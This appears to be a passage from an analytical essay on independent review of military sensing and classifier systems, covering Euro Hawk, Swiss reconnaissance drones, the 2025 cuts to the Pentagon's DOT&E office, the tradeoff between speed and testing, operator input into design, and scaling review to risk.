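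Secrecy also excluded people whom the drone might have affected. Van Aken said the inquiry's documents showed plans to lend the drone to the interior ministry and the foreign intelligence service, and that its sensors could record mobile phone connections over Germany. If so, a review of the original military purpose would have missed a significant new one, and the public learned about it only after the programme had collapsed.

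Some secrecy is necessary because an enemy who knew that a classifier fails at dusk would attack then. Koch told Dickmann that the German defence ministry regularly asks his institute what it may publish, and that publication is essential because much of the work on sensor data is relevant elsewhere. A programme can often publish its method, the number of operators in a trial and whether they met the pass mark while keeping the conditions of failure secret, but reviewers with clearance must still see everything.

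Sometimes the customer cannot get the information either. Koch warns that armed forces may end up with systems whose internal logic and data history they cannot inspect. He wants the forces to understand the algorithms, control the data and be able to update the systems themselves. The developers of his institute's demonstrator had this problem with Airbus's recognition software. A reviewer could not have learned from a heatmap whether the training images included covered civilian trucks.

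The Swiss army's reconnaissance drones show how a gap in responsibility can arise between suppliers. Elbit was to build the drones, and RUAG a system to detect and avoid other aircraft. The EFK, the Swiss federal audit office, found that the procurement agency had unintentionally become the general contractor for a development project and managed its suppliers poorly. The drones will not meet all the military requirements before 2029. A buyer who combines one company's camera with another's classifier takes on the same role, and has to secure the right to both companies' test data before signing.

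### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

In 1983, the US Congress created an independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Its staff oversee trials of major weapons under realistic conditions and report to Congress as well as to the defence secretary.

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that redundant and non-essential functions were slowing the delivery of the best systems to the forces. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

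GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Other counts of the original staff are higher. The office also reduced the number of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173. On these figures, there were about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts, nearly six just after and just under four in January.

Those averages understate the loss, because the office also lost its outside analysts. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reports that the Pentagon ended all of the Institute for Defense Analyses' work for the office. The institute also managed the test data. The remaining staff could not access the central collection of that data for about two months, according to a critical letter from members of Congress that quotes GAO (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).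 Some staff also had to oversee types of weapon they knew little about.

In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said that the office's second opinions might get worse, but that safety would not necessarily suffer because the services still run their own tests. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the capacity for oversight. Nobody has shown that a faulty weapon reached the troops because of the cuts, but it is too early to expect such evidence, and the office most likely to produce it now has fewer people.

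The campaign group POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains that the office concentrates on programmes above certain cost thresholds, so a small sensing project might never have been on the list. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of about 110 weapon projects on the Pentagon's "middle tier" route, which is meant for rapid prototyping and fielding. The letter cites GAO's concern that the services may be using such routes to avoid operational tests.

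### Speed

NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare* summarises the HFM-377 symposium, which had 180 participants from 28 countries. In it, the organisers warn that human factors may become "the first victim of speed (again)". The summary gives no earlier case to support "again", and specialists in human factors have an interest in protecting their field.

The warning is still plausible, because a trial with 20 operators takes weeks to arrange and is the obvious thing to cut when a manager has to save a month.

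War makes the pressure worse. The British inquiry found that the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado was missing communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. Iraq was firing missiles, so commanders had a reason to deploy the battery without it.

The case for speed is also strong, because soldiers can die when a sensor arrives late as well as when it makes mistakes. While Germany argued about Euro Hawk, its armed forces went without airborne signals intelligence. Hans-Peter Bartels, an opposition MP, said the gap had left the air force's ECR Tornados, which locate enemy radars, almost blind.

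A programme can make the comparison explicit. Suppose a new camera would help a base stop one extra attack a month, and a three-month review has a 20 per cent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise lead the base to fire on ten civilian boats over the camera's life. On average, the review lets three attacks through and prevents the base from firing on two civilian boats. A commander still has to weigh harm to the base against harm to civilians, but a better-designed review could make waiting less harmful. If the base could use the camera in daylight while testers examined it for use at night, it would avoid most of the harm from waiting.

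Field use can reveal problems that no reviewer imagined. Koch told Dickmann that some European drones had shown significant deficits in real operations, including in Ukraine. Repeated testing in operational environments was one of the approaches that participants discussed at the NATO symposium, according to its organisers.

However, operators can report only the problems they notice. They can easily tell when a drone loses its radio link, but not when a classifier misses a boat. A unit could use a poor classifier for a year and send back only positive reports unless somebody has time to check the classifier's records against radar or test boats.

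### What would make a review count?

The best evidence supports giving someone both reliable test results and the authority to stop a programme because of them. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, after operational tests showed that it offered little improvement over existing weapons. The tests came late, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion, but they prevented further spending on the gun.

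The Euro Hawk case suggests that stopping a programme should not depend on someone being brave enough to do it. A contract could release the money for each stage only after reviewers have accepted the evidence from the previous stage. A manager who wanted to continue without a test would then have to ask for an exception and sign it. This could put reviewers under pressure to accept weak evidence, so they would need protection too.

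Independent funding offers some protection, but the Pentagon's experience shows its limits. After the cuts, Congress required the defence secretary to request enough money each year for the test office to do its duties. The letter from the Office of Senator Warren argues that the department still does not meet this requirement. "Enough" is hard to enforce when the official who cut the office also prepares the request. Congress could instead set a minimum number of posts or give the office a fixed share of the money spent on the programmes it reviews. No trial shows which would work best, and a minimum can easily become the normal level.

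Published summaries let outsiders notice when a problem remains on the list year after year. US law requires an unclassified version of the test office's annual report, but by 31 July 2026 all the unclassified reports had disappeared from its website, according to the same letter. Germany's defence ministry, by contrast, began publishing a series of reports on major equipment projects in March 2015, after Euro Hawk. BMVg (2016), the third in the series, covers the search for a replacement. Publication by itself has not been shown to improve a design, and a summary that reports only cost and delay would give readers no information about operators.

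**Operators on the panel.** US submarine crews provide a modest but encouraging example of operators influencing design. The newer Virginia-class boats have a camera mast instead of a traditional periscope, and sailors found its joystick heavy and awkward. After young officers and sailors tried out ideas with designers, the Navy replaced the joystick with an ordinary video-game controller. The old controls cost about $38,000 and the new one less than $30, and the Navy said sailors learned to use it in minutes instead of hours.

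The first boats were already at sea, so operators were involved early in an upgrade, not in the original design. Their input also concerned the controls, and nobody published a comparison of how many ships the crews detected. It is harder to find documented cases where operators changed what a military sensing system detects or how it reports uncertainty. The controller was also a cheap change, and the Navy might have been less willing to agree if operators had asked for a different set of training images.

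A seat on a panel gives an operator little influence if a junior officer has to contradict an admiral. An operator could be given one specific power that doesn't depend on winning a vote, such as the right to demand that testers repeat a scenario. Operators can also be wrong about what helps them. Patton and colleagues found that an explanation raised trust but not accuracy, so panels should see measurements of operators' performance as well as hear from them.

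Scaling review to risk is the most practical answer to the complaint about delay, because a low-risk tool may need only an afternoon of review with a few users. Britain already scales approval to ethical risk, but no published comparison shows that its projects turn out better as a result.

The Pentagon's cost thresholds make sense for protecting taxpayers, but they can understate risk, since a $2 million classifier can mislead the crew of a $2 billion warship. A better rule would start from the worst decision a wrong label could cause, how quickly someone would have to make it, and whether they could check the label first. A cheap camera whose labels lead to gunfire within ten seconds would then get more scrutiny than an expensive one whose images analysts study for a week.
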